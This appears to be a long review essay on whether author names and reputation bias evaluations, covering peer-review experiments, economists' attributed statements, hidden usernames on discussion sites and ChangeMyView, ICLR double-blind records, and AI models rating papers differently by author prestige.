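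Their main objection is that the experiment had no comparison group. If acceptance depends partly on chance, a set of previously accepted papers will do worse the second time, whoever's name is on them. These journals rejected 80% of submissions, so if acceptance had been pure chance, the probability of at least eight rejections out of nine would have been about 44%. If a previously accepted paper had an even chance of being accepted again, it would have been about 2%. So the experiment is good evidence of bias only if reviewers otherwise agree with each other fairly well, which it didn't measure.

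At least one study suggests the opposite. Huber and colleagues describe work by the economists David Card and Stefano DellaVigna on submissions to four leading economics journals. Papers by more prominent authors received substantially more citations than other papers. Card and DellaVigna concluded that reviewers and editors were holding prolific authors to a higher standard. Fame can attract citations by itself, but they used a survey of economists to argue against that explanation. Because their study compares different papers, differences between those papers could affect the result, a problem that fixed-text experiments avoid. Still, it gives some reason not to assume that the large effect for one finance paper holds for academic publishing in general. Trials at computer science conferences provide further evidence, from many papers instead of one.

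### Claims credited to different people

People often meet an argument about AI as a sentence or two with a name attached, rather than as the many pages covered by a review. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) showed 2,425 economists in 19 countries the same fifteen short statements on subjects such as globalisation, intellectual property and fairness. Most of the statements were by prominent mainstream economists. Participants saw each statement with a mainstream source, a less mainstream source or no source, and rated their agreement on a five-point scale. For one statement, the two possible sources were the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek and Sigmund Freud.

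Attributing a statement to a less mainstream source instead of a mainstream one lowered agreement by 0.26 points, or 0.22 standard deviations. Removing the source lowered it by 0.41 points, or 0.35 standard deviations. The first change reduced agreement with twelve of the fifteen statements, and the second reduced it with all fifteen.

Part of the second effect may come from the instructions. Participants who saw no sources read a notice saying that the researchers had left the sources out so that people would judge only the content. This notice could make anyone more critical, and the other participants didn't see it.

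At the end of the survey, about 82% of participants said that people should reject a claim or argument only because of its substance. 18% thought that both the substance and the author's views mattered, and 0.5% would go by the author alone. Their behaviour differed from these stated views, but the comparison is slightly unfair to them. Someone can refuse to reject an argument because of its author and still give a bare claim some extra credit when an expert makes it. Many of the statements came with little supporting argument, so participants had little substance to judge.

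Javdani and Chang consider this defence and argue that if mainstream sources really are more credible, changing the source should affect economists of all political views about equally. But the altered sources tended to be further left than the originals, and the change lowered agreement by 0.05 standard deviations among economists on the far left and by 0.36 among those on the far right. Economists on the right were also more likely to say that only content should count. Removing the source had a similar effect across the political spectrum, which Javdani and Chang take as a sign of deference to authority in general.

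The political pattern is weaker evidence of bias than the researchers suggest. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source loses trust by saying things the listener finds unlikely. Economists who start with different beliefs will therefore come to trust different people, even if they all reason correctly. Still, the far left and the far right can't both be right about how reliable these sources are.

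*Who Said or What Said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports in its abstract that changing or removing the source affected economists with relevant expertise about as much as everyone else. This result is harder to excuse, because people who know a subject well should need the name less. The sources also had no effect on how confident participants were in their answers.

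This experiment may be more relevant to AI debates than its subject suggests, because both sources for each statement were usually prominent, so it mainly compares members of rival camps. The nearest AI equivalent would credit the same sentence about AI to a researcher famous for warning about it and to one famous for dismissing the warnings. Readers might well react to the researcher's camp, an effect that an experiment comparing only famous authors with unknown ones would miss.

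Logic puzzles are a purer test because the source of an argument should not affect how people judge its logic. *Persuasive Features of Scientific Explanations* describes an earlier experiment in which participants judged syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, attributed to either a Harvard psychologist or a mechanic. They accepted the psychologist's conclusions more often. The paper's own study gave only qualified support to this finding, and its authors say the original result needs replication.

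In the extreme case, nobody can evaluate the text. Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, gave 10,195 people in 24 countries impressive-sounding statements that meant nothing. Each participant read one from a scientist, pictured with a chalkboard, and one from a spiritual guru, pictured against stars. The researchers varied which statement went with which man. On a seven-point credibility scale, the scientist's statement scored 0.70 points higher on average, and it scored higher in every country. About 76% of participants rated it at or above the midpoint, compared with 55% for the guru's. The gap was smaller among more religious people, mostly because they found the guru more credible.

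Hoogeveen and colleagues had predicted no overall difference. They don't think the result shows simple gullibility. The typical answer was the exact midpoint, which many people probably used to mean they couldn't tell. People who can't make sense of a claim can reasonably fall back on their opinion of its source, and scientists have often been right about things that sounded absurd. The photographs and backgrounds changed along with the profession, so some of the effect could come from how the two men looked.

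A reader who can't follow the mathematics in a technical post about AI is in much the same position, and any upvote they give mostly reflects what they think of the author.

### Messengers on AI

An online experiment by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, comes closest to testing this on an AI subject. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts about AI's effect on the environment, or no text. Two texts said AI could greatly reduce energy use in buildings, and the other two warned that AI's demand for electricity could rival that of whole countries. In each pair, one text cited a scientist or a scientific study, and the other cited a news article.

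The message had a large effect on participants' views, while the messenger had almost no effect. Participants rated AI's environmental effect on a scale from −100 to 100, and those who read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The positive text raised this by 20.4 points when it cited scientists and by 20.7 when it cited the news. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points when it cited scientists and by 30.4 when it cited the news. Of the many outcomes tested, the messenger had a significant effect only on how much participants wanted a fridge with AI in it. One such result is not surprising with that many tests.

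The small difference doesn't show that reputation is irrelevant to opinions about AI. The paired texts were identical except for a few words such as "a recent scientific study" or "a recent news article", and none named a person. The news versions relayed the same research, so a reader who trusts scientists had almost as much reason to believe them as to believe the scientists directly. Justified weighting would therefore produce only a small difference. Hahn and colleagues' energy-drink experiment had a similar outcome when the message contained test results. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports another case in which changing the apparent source had little effect.

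Most recent studies of opinion about AI risk haven't tested whether an author's name affects how people receive an argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning about how different safety arguments changed their views, but the survey didn't vary who made the arguments. The experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) varied only the text of articles about AI. Some people read articles with human-like language, some read articles without it, and a further group read articles about severe, large-scale dangers.

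*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The newcomers may have been responding to the arguments, to the standing of the people making them or to the rest of the audience. Separating these influences would require giving the same talk under different names.

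### Comparing the effects

The experiments used different scales, but most of their results convert roughly to standard deviations. For the recommendations in finance and surgery, the conversion takes the ratio of the odds of a favourable verdict under the two names and multiplies its natural logarithm by √3/π, or about 0.55.

| Text | Comparison | Result | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
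| Finance paper | Laureate against no name | 23% and 48% reject | 0.64 |
| Finance paper | No name against junior author | 48% and 65% reject | 0.39 |
| Surgical manuscript | Two eminent surgeons against no names | 87% and 68% accept | 0.63 |
| Economists' statements | Mainstream against less mainstream source | 0.26 points out of 5 | 0.22 |
| Economists' statements | Mainstream source against none | 0.41 points out of 5 | 0.35 |
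| Meaningless statements | Scientist against guru | 0.70 points out of 7 | 0.41 |
| AI and the environment | Scientist against news article | 0.3 to 2 points on a 200-point scale | Close to zero |

In both finance and surgery, famous names roughly tripled the odds of a favourable recommendation. The close match is partly luck, because the surgery experiment had only 119 reviewers and its true odds ratio could plausibly be anything from about 1.2 to 8. The AI experiment had a null result, but Brodeur and colleagues planned for enough participants to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, so they could have missed an effect a little smaller than the one Javdani and Chang found.

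Justified weighting predicts that names should matter less when readers have more to go on. Comparisons within a single experiment are a safer test of this than comparisons between the experiments in the table. Reviewers with a whole paper reacted more strongly to names than economists with a sentence or two, which seems to contradict the prediction, but a Nobel laureate and an unknown researcher differ far more in standing than two well-known economists do, and deciding whether to publish a paper is different from agreeing with a claim.

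Those comparisons mostly suggest that the reviewers and the economists relied too much on names. Smith's name improved ratings of figures that everyone could see, and relevant expertise did not make economists less sensitive to the source. Huber and colleagues also compared reviewers with many citations to those with few, and found no sign that the more cited ones were less affected by the name on the manuscript. Citations are a crude measure of how well someone can check a particular model, but if knowledge of the field protected reviewers much, this comparison should probably have shown some effect.

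The public's responses are easier to defend. People gave the scientist more credit than the guru when they had no other information, and they treated a study and a news report of similar research almost alike. Whether the overall gap in recommendations on the finance paper is defensible depends on how much reviewers left unchecked, since a reviewer who skipped the derivations had some reason to favour Smith. An experimenter could test this by planting a serious mistake in the model and seeing whether reviewers who work through that step still forgive it more often under the famous name.

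## Field experiments: hiding names on discussion sites

Unlike peer reviewers, readers on a discussion site scroll past most posts, vote on a few, and have no duty to be fair. To study how these readers respond to names, researchers have hidden usernames or status points on live sites and compared posts that displayed the author's degree with posts that didn't.

### The same comment with and without a name

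The largest of these experiments ran for 89 weeks on a news site similar to Reddit, where people vote comments up or down. Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues (*Identity effects in social media*, 2023) hid the username on each comment from some of its viewers. For any comment, this was a random 5% of viewers, according to an abstract of an earlier version (Taylor, *New Working Paper*). The sample included more than 6,400 viewers and nearly 350,000 comments by 3,725 people (MIT Sloan, 2022).

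Whether a viewer saw the commenter's name was random, so if viewers who saw it voted differently on the same person's comments from those who didn't, the difference couldn't come from that person's skill, choice of topics or timing. A single comment had only about 36 recorded viewings, perhaps two of them without a name, which is far too few to compare. But the average commenter wrote about 94 comments, which together had roughly 170 nameless viewings, enough to start estimating what difference a particular kind of name makes.

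Both groups saw a comment after it had received the same earlier votes, and in the position on the page those votes had given it. The comparison therefore leaves out any advantage the name had already gained from earlier voters. It also compares a name with no name, rather than with a stranger's name, and a missing username may have looked odd.

Showing commenters' names made upvotes slightly more likely on average, though the estimate was barely distinguishable from zero. The effect depended on the commenter's reputation, measured by past upvotes. When names were visible, commenters with good reputations got more upvotes and replies, while those with poor reputations got more downvotes, fewer upvotes and fewer replies.

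### What the 28% to 61% refers to

Taylor and colleagues report that names accounted for between 28% and 61% of the variation in voting associated with a commenter's reputation, how much they had posted, and whether they had previously upvoted the viewer's contributions. *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media* (Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit, 2024), a reanalysis of the data, gives the formula behind these percentages.

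Reputation predicts votes even on nameless comments, presumably because people who have been writing well tend to go on doing so. For upvotes, the strength of this link was 0.424 in the model's units. Showing the name added 0.163, and 0.163 is 28% of the two figures combined. The other percentages come from the same calculation:

| Fact about the commenter | Vote | Link when the name is hidden | Change when the name is shown | Reported share |
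|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Up | 0.424 | +0.163 | 28% |
| Reputation | Down | −0.129 | −0.199 | 61% |
| Amount posted | Up | −0.207 | +0.127 | 38% |
| Amount posted | Down | 0.060 | +0.064 | 52% |
| Has upvoted the viewer | Up | 3.055 | +2.495 | 45% |
| Has upvoted the viewer | Down | −0.934 | −1.183 | 56% |

The 61% is a share of the link between reputation and downvotes, and that link is a small part of what makes people vote. The whole model, with names and reputation included, explains about 7% of the variation in upvotes and 4% of the variation in downvotes. MIT Sloan misread the 61% in its press release, which says that names explained over half of the variance in people's decisions to vote up or down.

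When names were hidden, people who had posted more got fewer upvotes. Showing their names cancelled about three-fifths of that penalty. The 38% is calculated from these two effects, which have opposite signs, so it isn't really a share of anything.

The last two rows are the experiment's best evidence of bias. When the name was visible, the link between a viewer's vote and past upvotes from the commenter became about 80% stronger. People who upvote each other probably share tastes or opinions, but shared taste also affects votes on nameless comments, so the increase looks more like friendship or returning a favour than a judgement of the comment. The reputation rows are harder to interpret, because the experiment had no separate measure of which comments were accurate.

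Viewers also voted faster when they could see the author's name. Taylor and colleagues take this as a sign that they used the name as a mental shortcut. That seems plausible, but viewers with good reason to trust an author would also need less time, so speed alone doesn't show whether they were biased or giving the name sensible weight.

Chand and colleagues ran the original code on the original data and got nearly the same results, with shares of 26% to 60% for votes. Their abstract gives a wider range of 15% to 60%, which makes the reanalysis sound more damaging than it is. The 15% is for replies, which the original range left out, and it comes from an effect too small to distinguish from zero. A different statistical model gave similar estimates. These checks make a computing mistake unlikely, but they don't show that users of another site would behave the same way.

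### Hidden points on ChangeMyView

ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, records changes of mind as well as votes. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a point, called a delta, to challengers who change their minds. The forum displays each challenger's delta total beside their username.

For *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022) hid the point totals of a random half of 19,965 challengers who had at least one point. The experiment ran from late December 2020 to early March 2021, with the consent of the moderators but not the users. A script removed the totals every minute because the forum's software restored them whenever someone earned another point.

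The usernames stayed visible, so regulars could still recognise a challenger with 150 points. To everyone else, that challenger looked like someone who had never persuaded anybody. This is closer to comparing an established author with a newcomer than blanking the username would be.

Hiding the points had opposite effects on different groups:

- For the 18,892 challengers with 1 to 9 points, it made no detectable difference.
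- For the 844 with 10 to 39 points, it raised the persuasion rate by 84%, from about 1.4% to 2.6%.
- For the 229 with 40 points or more, it cut the persuasion rate by 41%, from about 5.7% to 3.3%.

The evidence that showing the points had an effect is weaker than Manzoor and colleagues claim. They call it "strong evidence of status bias", by which they mean any effect of showing the points, deserved or not. The 95% confidence intervals are a gain of about 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points for the middle group and a loss of about 0.1 to 4.6 points for the top group. The average effect across all challengers was zero. The researchers had sorted people into seven bands before the experiment, but they merged these into three groups after seeing which way each band had moved, which makes chance patterns look more convincing. Among the seven original bands, only those with 10 to 19 points and with 100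 or more showed a statistically significant effect, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing seven bands.

The most successful challengers plausibly benefit from their point totals, but the penalty for the middle group is harder to explain. Manzoor and colleagues suggest that most posters view a total of 10 to 19 negatively and don't notice a smaller one. Perhaps posters take a total in that range as a sign that someone argues for points, but not that they are especially good at it. Without a second experiment, this explanation is a guess, and the penalty itself might not hold up.

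The persuasion rates are also averages per person rather than per argument. If every challenge counts equally, 5.8% succeeded in both the middle and lowest groups, compared with 6.5% in the top group. The middle group's average of around 2% per person suggests that many of its members posted rarely or not at all during those ten weeks. Hiding someone's points could also have affected the averages if it changed how often they took part.

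Among challengers with at least 100 points, hiding the points reduced success rates most for those who wrote the longest replies, by 6.5 percentage points more than for those who wrote the shortest. Long replies take more work to check, so this fits the prediction that names matter less when readers scrutinise an argument more. But this group included only 72 challengers, and the experimenters didn't assign reply length at random, so those who wrote longer replies may have differed in other ways.

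The points also seem to have changed how posters argued back. Manzoor and colleagues trained a language model to count how many passages of a challenger's argument the poster tried to rebut. Posters rebutted more passages from challengers with fewer than 40 points when the total was visible than when it was hidden. They rebutted fewer from those with 40 or more, though that difference could be due to chance. In testing, the model missed more than half of the rebuttals. The result still suggests how a newcomer's critique could end up looking worse than an established author's identical one. If readers question weak steps only in the newcomer's version, anyone who reads the thread later will see objections only to that version.

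### Seven years of debates

*Influence via Ethos*, an earlier project by Manzoor and other colleagues, used seven years of ChangeMyView records covering more than a million debates, with nothing hidden from participants. The study estimates that ten additional reputation points raise a challenger's chance of persuading the poster by 31% of the platform's average. Slides from an early version (Manzoor 2020, *Equitable Persuasion in Incentivized Deliberation*) give that average as about 3.5%, so ten points would add roughly one percentage point.

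Persuasive people earn more points, so simply comparing challengers with many and few points would confuse reputation with skill. The researchers needed an instrumental variable, something that had affected challengers' points without affecting how persuasive they are now. They chose how late a challenger's past replies had arrived in the queue.

*Winning Arguments* (2016) reports that the average discussion on the forum has 54 replies. By the time a late reply arrives, the poster is paying less attention and other people have made the obvious arguments. If two debaters are equally skilled but one has usually replied third and the other thirtieth, the early one should have more points, mostly because of better timing. If both now reply to the same post at the same point in the discussion, and the one with more points succeeds more often, the points are probably the reason. The researchers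 also adjusted for each person's past success rate and for the wording of the reply.

The method fails if past timing is connected to present success in some other way. For example, people who reply early may be keener and therefore write better arguments. Adjusting for the wording should remove much of that problem, as long as the adjustment captures what makes an argument good.

A table in Manzoor's slides shows that among challengers with the same past success rate, those who had usually replied later had more points, the opposite of what the timing explanation predicts. People with the same success rate can differ in points only if some have debated more often. The method may therefore be comparing frequent debaters with less frequent ones, at least in this early version, which estimated the effect of ten points at 26%. That would matter less if practice doesn't make people more persuasive,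 and the slides report no detectable improvement with experience.

Both the records and the experiment show that a large point total helps. Their results differ for challengers with 10 to 39 points, although a single average for the effect of ten points could easily hide a penalty in that range. Their results also match for long replies. Manzoor's slides divide a challenger's advantage between reputation and skill, and reputation's share rises from 82% for the shortest replies to 89% for the longest. That share falls from 90% to 83% as the poster's own opinion gets longer, perhaps because people who have written a lot about a subject care more about it and read the replies more carefully.

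### Degree labels on science forums

Two Reddit forums, r/science and r/EverythingScience, let users display a degree beside their name after sending proof to the moderators. *Trust me, I have a Ph.D* (Park, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) compared posts from 2014 to 2017 with and without these labels, matching each labelled post with five unlabelled ones that had similar topics and titles and came from users with similar karma.

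On r/science, posts with a doctoral label scored 188 points higher than their matches, with a standard error of 43, and drew about 42 more comments. Labels for master's degrees and graduate students were associated with gains of about 65 points, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. On r/EverythingScience, which accepts more casual material, only doctoral labels made a clear difference, of about 14 points.

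The average score on r/science was 144 while the median was 1, so a few very popular posts could produce most of the 188-point difference. A typical post may have gained less.

The comparison is also much weaker evidence than an experiment. Posts on r/science link to recent peer-reviewed research, and Park and colleagues judged the posts' quality mainly from features of the title, such as its length and readability. People with doctorates may be better at choosing important papers, which no measure of the title would capture. The researchers also found that leaving past reputation out of the matching reversed the apparent effect of a master's degree, so accounting for some other omitted factor might change the results as much.

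A label can't affect readers who don't notice or understand it. *Virtual lab coats*, an experiment on badges that verify who wrote a social media post, found no clear effect on how credible the source seemed at first viewing, but the badges clearly raised credibility once participants had learned what they meant. Regular users of a forum have had years to learn what its labels mean, while a visitor may overlook them.

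### Separating names from earlier votes

On most sites, a reader who sees a respected name also sees the votes it has already attracted. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor isolated the effect of the votes. They randomly gave some new comments on a news site similar to Reddit an artificial good or bad rating, without changing the names. MIT News reports that the experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments.

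The next viewer was 32% more likely to upvote a comment that had received an artificial boost, and these comments ended up with ratings 25% higher than untouched ones. An artificial bad rating had no lasting effect on average, because some people added more bad ratings while others countered with good ones.

In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary of the experiment, Taylor (2013) reports little evidence that votes rose because a boosted comment attracted a friendlier set of voters. The proportion of votes that were upvotes changed within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect came from people judging the comment differently.

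If the same pattern held, a quick upvote from a known author's followers could therefore leave a post about 25% ahead, even if every later reader ignored the name. The experiments that hide names or points don't capture this effect, because everyone in them sees the same earlier votes. Total karma includes this effect, which is one reason it could show a larger gap than any individual reader's reaction to the name would produce.

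The correction of bad ratings protects newcomers less than it seems to. The sociologist Duncan Watts, who did earlier experiments on social influence, described it to MIT News as "friends" stepping in, and a newcomer has no friends on the site. Someone also has to see a badly rated comment to correct its rating, and many sites move such comments out of sight.

People followed the artificial upvotes in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics or information technology. They might likewise follow early votes in arguments about AI policy but not in technical debates about AI. Gwern's small coin-flip test of early reactions on LessWrong is the only direct evidence from that forum.

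### Ranking by votes cast without names

Taylor and colleagues propose that sites hide names from a random subset of viewers and use those viewers' votes as one of the signals for ranking comments. A comment by an unknown author could then rise because people liked it without knowing who wrote it. Most viewers would still see names, so known authors would keep whatever motivation comes from building a reputation.

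They tested this only in a simulation, where it improved the quality of what people saw. That result depends on how they defined quality. If quality means whatever people upvote when they can't see names, a ranking that includes such votes is almost certain to do better. No site appears to have tried this ranking and then checked whether the comments it promoted were more accurate or useful.

Small forums have few voters, which makes this kind of experiment hard to run. If 600 people open a post and a tenth of them vote, hiding the author's name from 5% of readers would produce three votes from people who couldn't see it, too few to rank the post reliably. A forum would have to hide names from perhaps half its readers, and many of them would dislike it. Regular readers would also recognise some authors from their style or from references to their earlier posts.

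Nameless votes also discard good evidence along with bias, so the proposal makes most sense for self-contained arguments, and as one signal among several.

Manzoor and colleagues warn that hiding status completely would probably reduce participation, since many people work to earn it. They suggest gentler changes, such as replacing exact totals with colours that show status only roughly, or making readers click to see it. LessWrong's optional setting for hiding names is already a mild change of this kind, but the people who switch it on are probably those who worry most about being influenced by names, so their votes might differ from other people's even without the setting.

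### How far the results carry over to AI safety forums

Like these sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum have lasting usernames and running totals of points. ChangeMyView is probably the closest match, since its users write arguments for people who disagree with them. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of persuasion on the forum, notes that firm moderation and an emphasis on good faith make its exchanges unusually cooperative. LessWrong's screening of newcomers may have a similar effect. The study also warns that a delta records only a change of mind the poster admits to, so it misses partial, private and delayed ones.

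Readers usually learn more from a name on an AI safety forum than from a username on a news site. They may associate it with a laboratory, a research agenda and well-known essays, and they may know the person. The name's effect could therefore be larger, and more of that effect could be justified. Posts are also longer and more technical than news comments, and both ChangeMyView studies suggest that reputation matters more when there is more to read. However, many readers of these forums may be less influenced by names because they know the subject well and try to judge arguments on their merits, though the economists who endorsed that principle were still influenced by names.

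The voting systems differ too. LessWrong and the EA Forum don't reveal who cast a karma vote, which makes it harder for users to return favours, though they can still favour their friends. Separate agreement votes may stop some people from downvoting a good comment just because they disagree with it. But because LessWrong weights votes by karma, any favouritism among established users would affect the totals more than it did on the news site.

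A forum could test all this by hiding authors' names instead of showing false ones, so no reader would be deceived about who wrote a post. Suppose 600 people open each post and half of them see no name. With about eleven posts by well-known authors, the forum would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8% in the share of readers who upvote. In practice it would need more posts, because the same people read many of them and follow each other's votes unless the forum also hides votes. It would also need a second set of posts, by newcomers, who have fewer readers.

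Such a test should hide names on the front page as well as inside posts, because the experiments on the news site and ChangeMyView measured only what happened to comments and replies in discussions people were already reading.

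## Conference records: machine-learning papers reviewed with and without visible authors

Researchers publish much of the technical work on AI safety at large, general machine-learning conferences. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is especially useful for studying reputation because it publishes the reviews, scores and decisions for every paper it considers, and eventually names the authors, even for rejected papers. Three or four reviewers usually score each paper, the authors reply, and a more senior researcher, called the area chair, decides whether to accept it.

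Most large AI conferences use double-blind review. In November 2025, a bug in OpenReview, the website that hosts reviewing for many of them, revealed who had written and reviewed which papers at ICLR and several other conferences. Zhao, Chen and colleagues report in *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) that some people responded by calling for fully open review.

Reviewers can also learn who wrote a paper in more ordinary ways. Many authors post a preprint, a public version of a paper, before reviewers see the submission. Shah (2023), in *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review*, collects several estimates of how often reviewers see these papers or identify their authors. Just over half the papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2019 were on the preprint server arXiv, and 21% of those had already been seen by at least one of their reviewers. At two leading conferences, more than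 a third of reviewers searched online for a paper they were reviewing. When three conferences asked reviewers to guess the authors, most didn't try, but 72% to 85% of the guesses included at least one correct name. So at a double-blind conference, some reviewers know who the authors are and many don't.

### The WSDM experiment

In 2017 the Web Search and Data Mining conference (WSDM) still showed reviewers the authors' names. Before recommending a change, its organisers ran an experiment, reported in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017). They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups of 121, only one of which could see names and institutions, and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group.

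Reviewers first looked through titles and abstracts and bid for the papers they wanted to review. Those who saw authors' names bid for about 20 papers on average, compared with 25 for those who didn't, and slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies. Famous authors gained no clear advantage at this stage.

The names had more influence on the recommendations. Tomkins and colleagues estimated how much a famous author or institution raised the odds that a reviewer who saw the names would recommend acceptance, adjusting for the scores from reviewers who didn't see them. The last column of this table applies each estimate to a paper that would otherwise have a 25% chance of that recommendation.

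| Feature of the paper | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval | Chance rises from 25% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous author | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.5 | 35% |
| Top university | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.3 | 34% |
| Top company | 2.10 | 1.3 to 3.4 | 41% |

A famous author was someone with at least three earlier WSDM papers and at least 100 publications. The top companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! and Facebook. Reviewers who saw names weren't more generous overall, so the advantage for well-known authors and institutions put everyone else at a disadvantage.

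Reviewers were randomly assigned to groups, but the assignment of papers within each group depended on the bids. A reviewer who could see names may have bid on a paper because they already liked the author's work.

Shah mentions that other researchers have questioned the experiment's methods. One possible problem is that the blind scores are a poor measure of quality, since two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38. If famous authors really write better papers, adjusting for the average of two blind scores removes only about 55% of their advantage in quality, and the rest looks like an effect of the name. By a rough calculation, this could explain the whole famous-author result if their papers were about three-quarters of a standard deviation better on blind scores. That would be a large difference, so noise in the scores probably isn't the full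 explanation, but the true multiplier may well be below 1.63.

### ICLR's switch to double-blind review

ICLR began hiding authors' names in 2018. In *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021) compared scores before and after the change, using authors' past citations as a measure of prestige. Their first test found no sign that the link between prestige and scores had weakened. They then divided the papers into thirds by prestige. Scores in the top third were lower in 2018 than in 2017, while scores in the other two thirds hardly changed.

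If that pattern is right, visible names had mostly helped prominent authors without lowering unknown authors' scores much. In the experiment with the Nobel laureate, by contrast, the famous name helped and the unknown one hurt. But Sun and colleagues looked at thirds only after the first test had failed, and the papers in the two years were different. They found no similar drop between 2018 and 2019, both double-blind years, which makes ordinary year-to-year variation a less likely explanation.

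*Uncovering Latent Biases in Text* (Manzoor and Shah, 2020) used the same change to study institutions, and Shah reports that it found a bias towards top-ranked ones. It too found no significant change in ratings between later pairs of years, when authors' names stayed hidden.

The lower scores for prestigious authors didn't significantly change whose papers were accepted. ICLR accepted about half its submissions at the time, and many of the affected papers were good enough to be accepted anyway. Reviewers also disagreed more once the names were hidden. Sun and colleagues suggest that reviewers had used the names as a shared cue, so their earlier agreement may partly have reflected the authors' standing.

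The share of papers that authors posted only after the decision also rose, from 12% in 2017 to 55% in 2018.

### Ratings at ICLR 2026

Zhao and colleagues studied more than 18,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They treated a paper as "de facto open" if a preprint appeared before reviewing began on 10 October 2025, and "de facto blind" if none appeared before the decisions came out in January. They excluded papers whose preprints appeared in between. Of the 13,726 papers that received a decision, 38% were open and 49% were blind.

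Their model assumes that a reviewer who can't see the author treats the author as average, while a reviewer who can see the author gives some weight, γ, to reputation. Opening the review then gives each author this bonus:

bonus = γ × (author's reputation − average reputation)

An author of average reputation gains nothing from being visible to reviewers, and authors below the average lose. To estimate γ, the researchers measured how steeply ratings rose with reputation in each group, then subtracted the slope in the blind group from the slope in the open group. Better-known authors may write better papers, but the subtraction removes that effect if it is equally strong in both groups.

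Their main measure of reputation sorted institutions into ten tiers. The slopes below show how many points the average rating rose per tier, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Whose institution counts | Blind slope | Open slope | Difference (γ) | p value | Effect from bottom to top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.007 | 0.306 | 0.06 points |
| Most prestigious author | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.015 | 0.041 | 0.14 points |
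| Average of all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.19 points |

The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true γ were zero. Only the last result would remain significant after a simple correction for testing three versions. Measures based on citations and publications showed a difference in the same direction, but covered too few authors for the researchers to test it.

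These effects are small. Reviewers could choose only 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, so even a gain of 0.19 points is equivalent to about one reviewer in ten moving up one step. Most of the link between reputation and ratings also appeared in the blind group. That part of the link may reflect better papers, although some reviewers in the blind group probably guessed the authors.

A small change in rating matters most for papers near the acceptance line. Zhao and colleagues found that reputation was most strongly linked to whether a paper reached an average rating of about 3.5 in the blind group and 4.5 in the open group. When they measured reputation by the most prestigious author's institution, each higher tier in the open group was associated with a 2.5-point rise in the percentage of papers reaching 4.5. The rise was only 0.2 points for a rating of 2 and 0.3 for a rating of 7. Adding the same small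 bonus to every paper would push more papers past 4.5 than past 7, because many have ratings near the middle. The larger rise at 4.5 therefore doesn't mean that reviewers favoured borderline papers more than others.

Authors also choose whether to post a preprint, and those who posted early came from more prestigious institutions on average. If famous groups are especially likely to post their best work early, the open slope would be steeper even if reviewers ignored names. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe their estimate as an upper bound on the reputation effect.

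The average effect of 0.19 points is better understood as an upper bound on the effect of having a preprint, because many reviewers never see the preprint. If only a quarter of reviewers knew who the authors were, that average would mean an effect of about 0.76 points on those who did. The OpenReview leak also happened between the start of reviewing and the decisions, so the blind group may not have stayed blind.

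### The same papers with AI reviewers

To vary the author while keeping the paper the same, Zhao and colleagues had five AI models review 600 of the submissions. Each model rated every paper four times: once with no author information, and once each with the author described as less established, as mid-career, and as a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations. The models usually received only the abstract and introduction.

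Four of the five models rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when its author was well known rather than less established. The difference was 0.5 points for Claude Opus 5, while the fifth model, GPT-5.6 Sol, didn't show the effect. The average gap was 0.39 points when the models were given only the abstract and 0.32 when they were also given the main text. However, the study also reports an average gap of 0.18 for what appears to be the same setting as the 0.32 figure, so the exact size is unclear.

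The simulation shows that the description of the author affected these models, but not that human reviewers react the same way, although Zhao and colleagues say it closes the gap left by their observational data. The models' ratings correlated at only about 0.35 with those of the human reviewers. Every model also received an explicit description of the author's standing, while a human reviewer at ICLR would have had to come across the preprint.

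### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Area chairs have the most freedom over papers whose reviewer scores are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied 10,416 such papers submitted to ICLR from 2019 to 2025. They preregistered their main tests and split the data into two parts to see whether results repeated. Area chairs accepted papers with no author from a top-25 institution less often than other papers with the same reviewer scores, by 0.5 percentage points in one part and 1.6 in the other.

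Almost the whole gap was among papers with a preprint posted before the decision, which had a disadvantage of 3.4 points, compared with 0.2 for the rest. This comparison wasn't one of the main preregistered tests, and it has the same problem that authors chose when to post. Still, one would expect this pattern if area chairs were responding to names.

The overall gap is uncertain because the researchers often got gaps as large as the real ones when they randomly shuffled which papers counted as prestigious. The evidence was stronger for ICLR 2026, which they had set aside as a fresh test. The gap there was 2.8 points, and only about 3% of random shuffles produced one that large.

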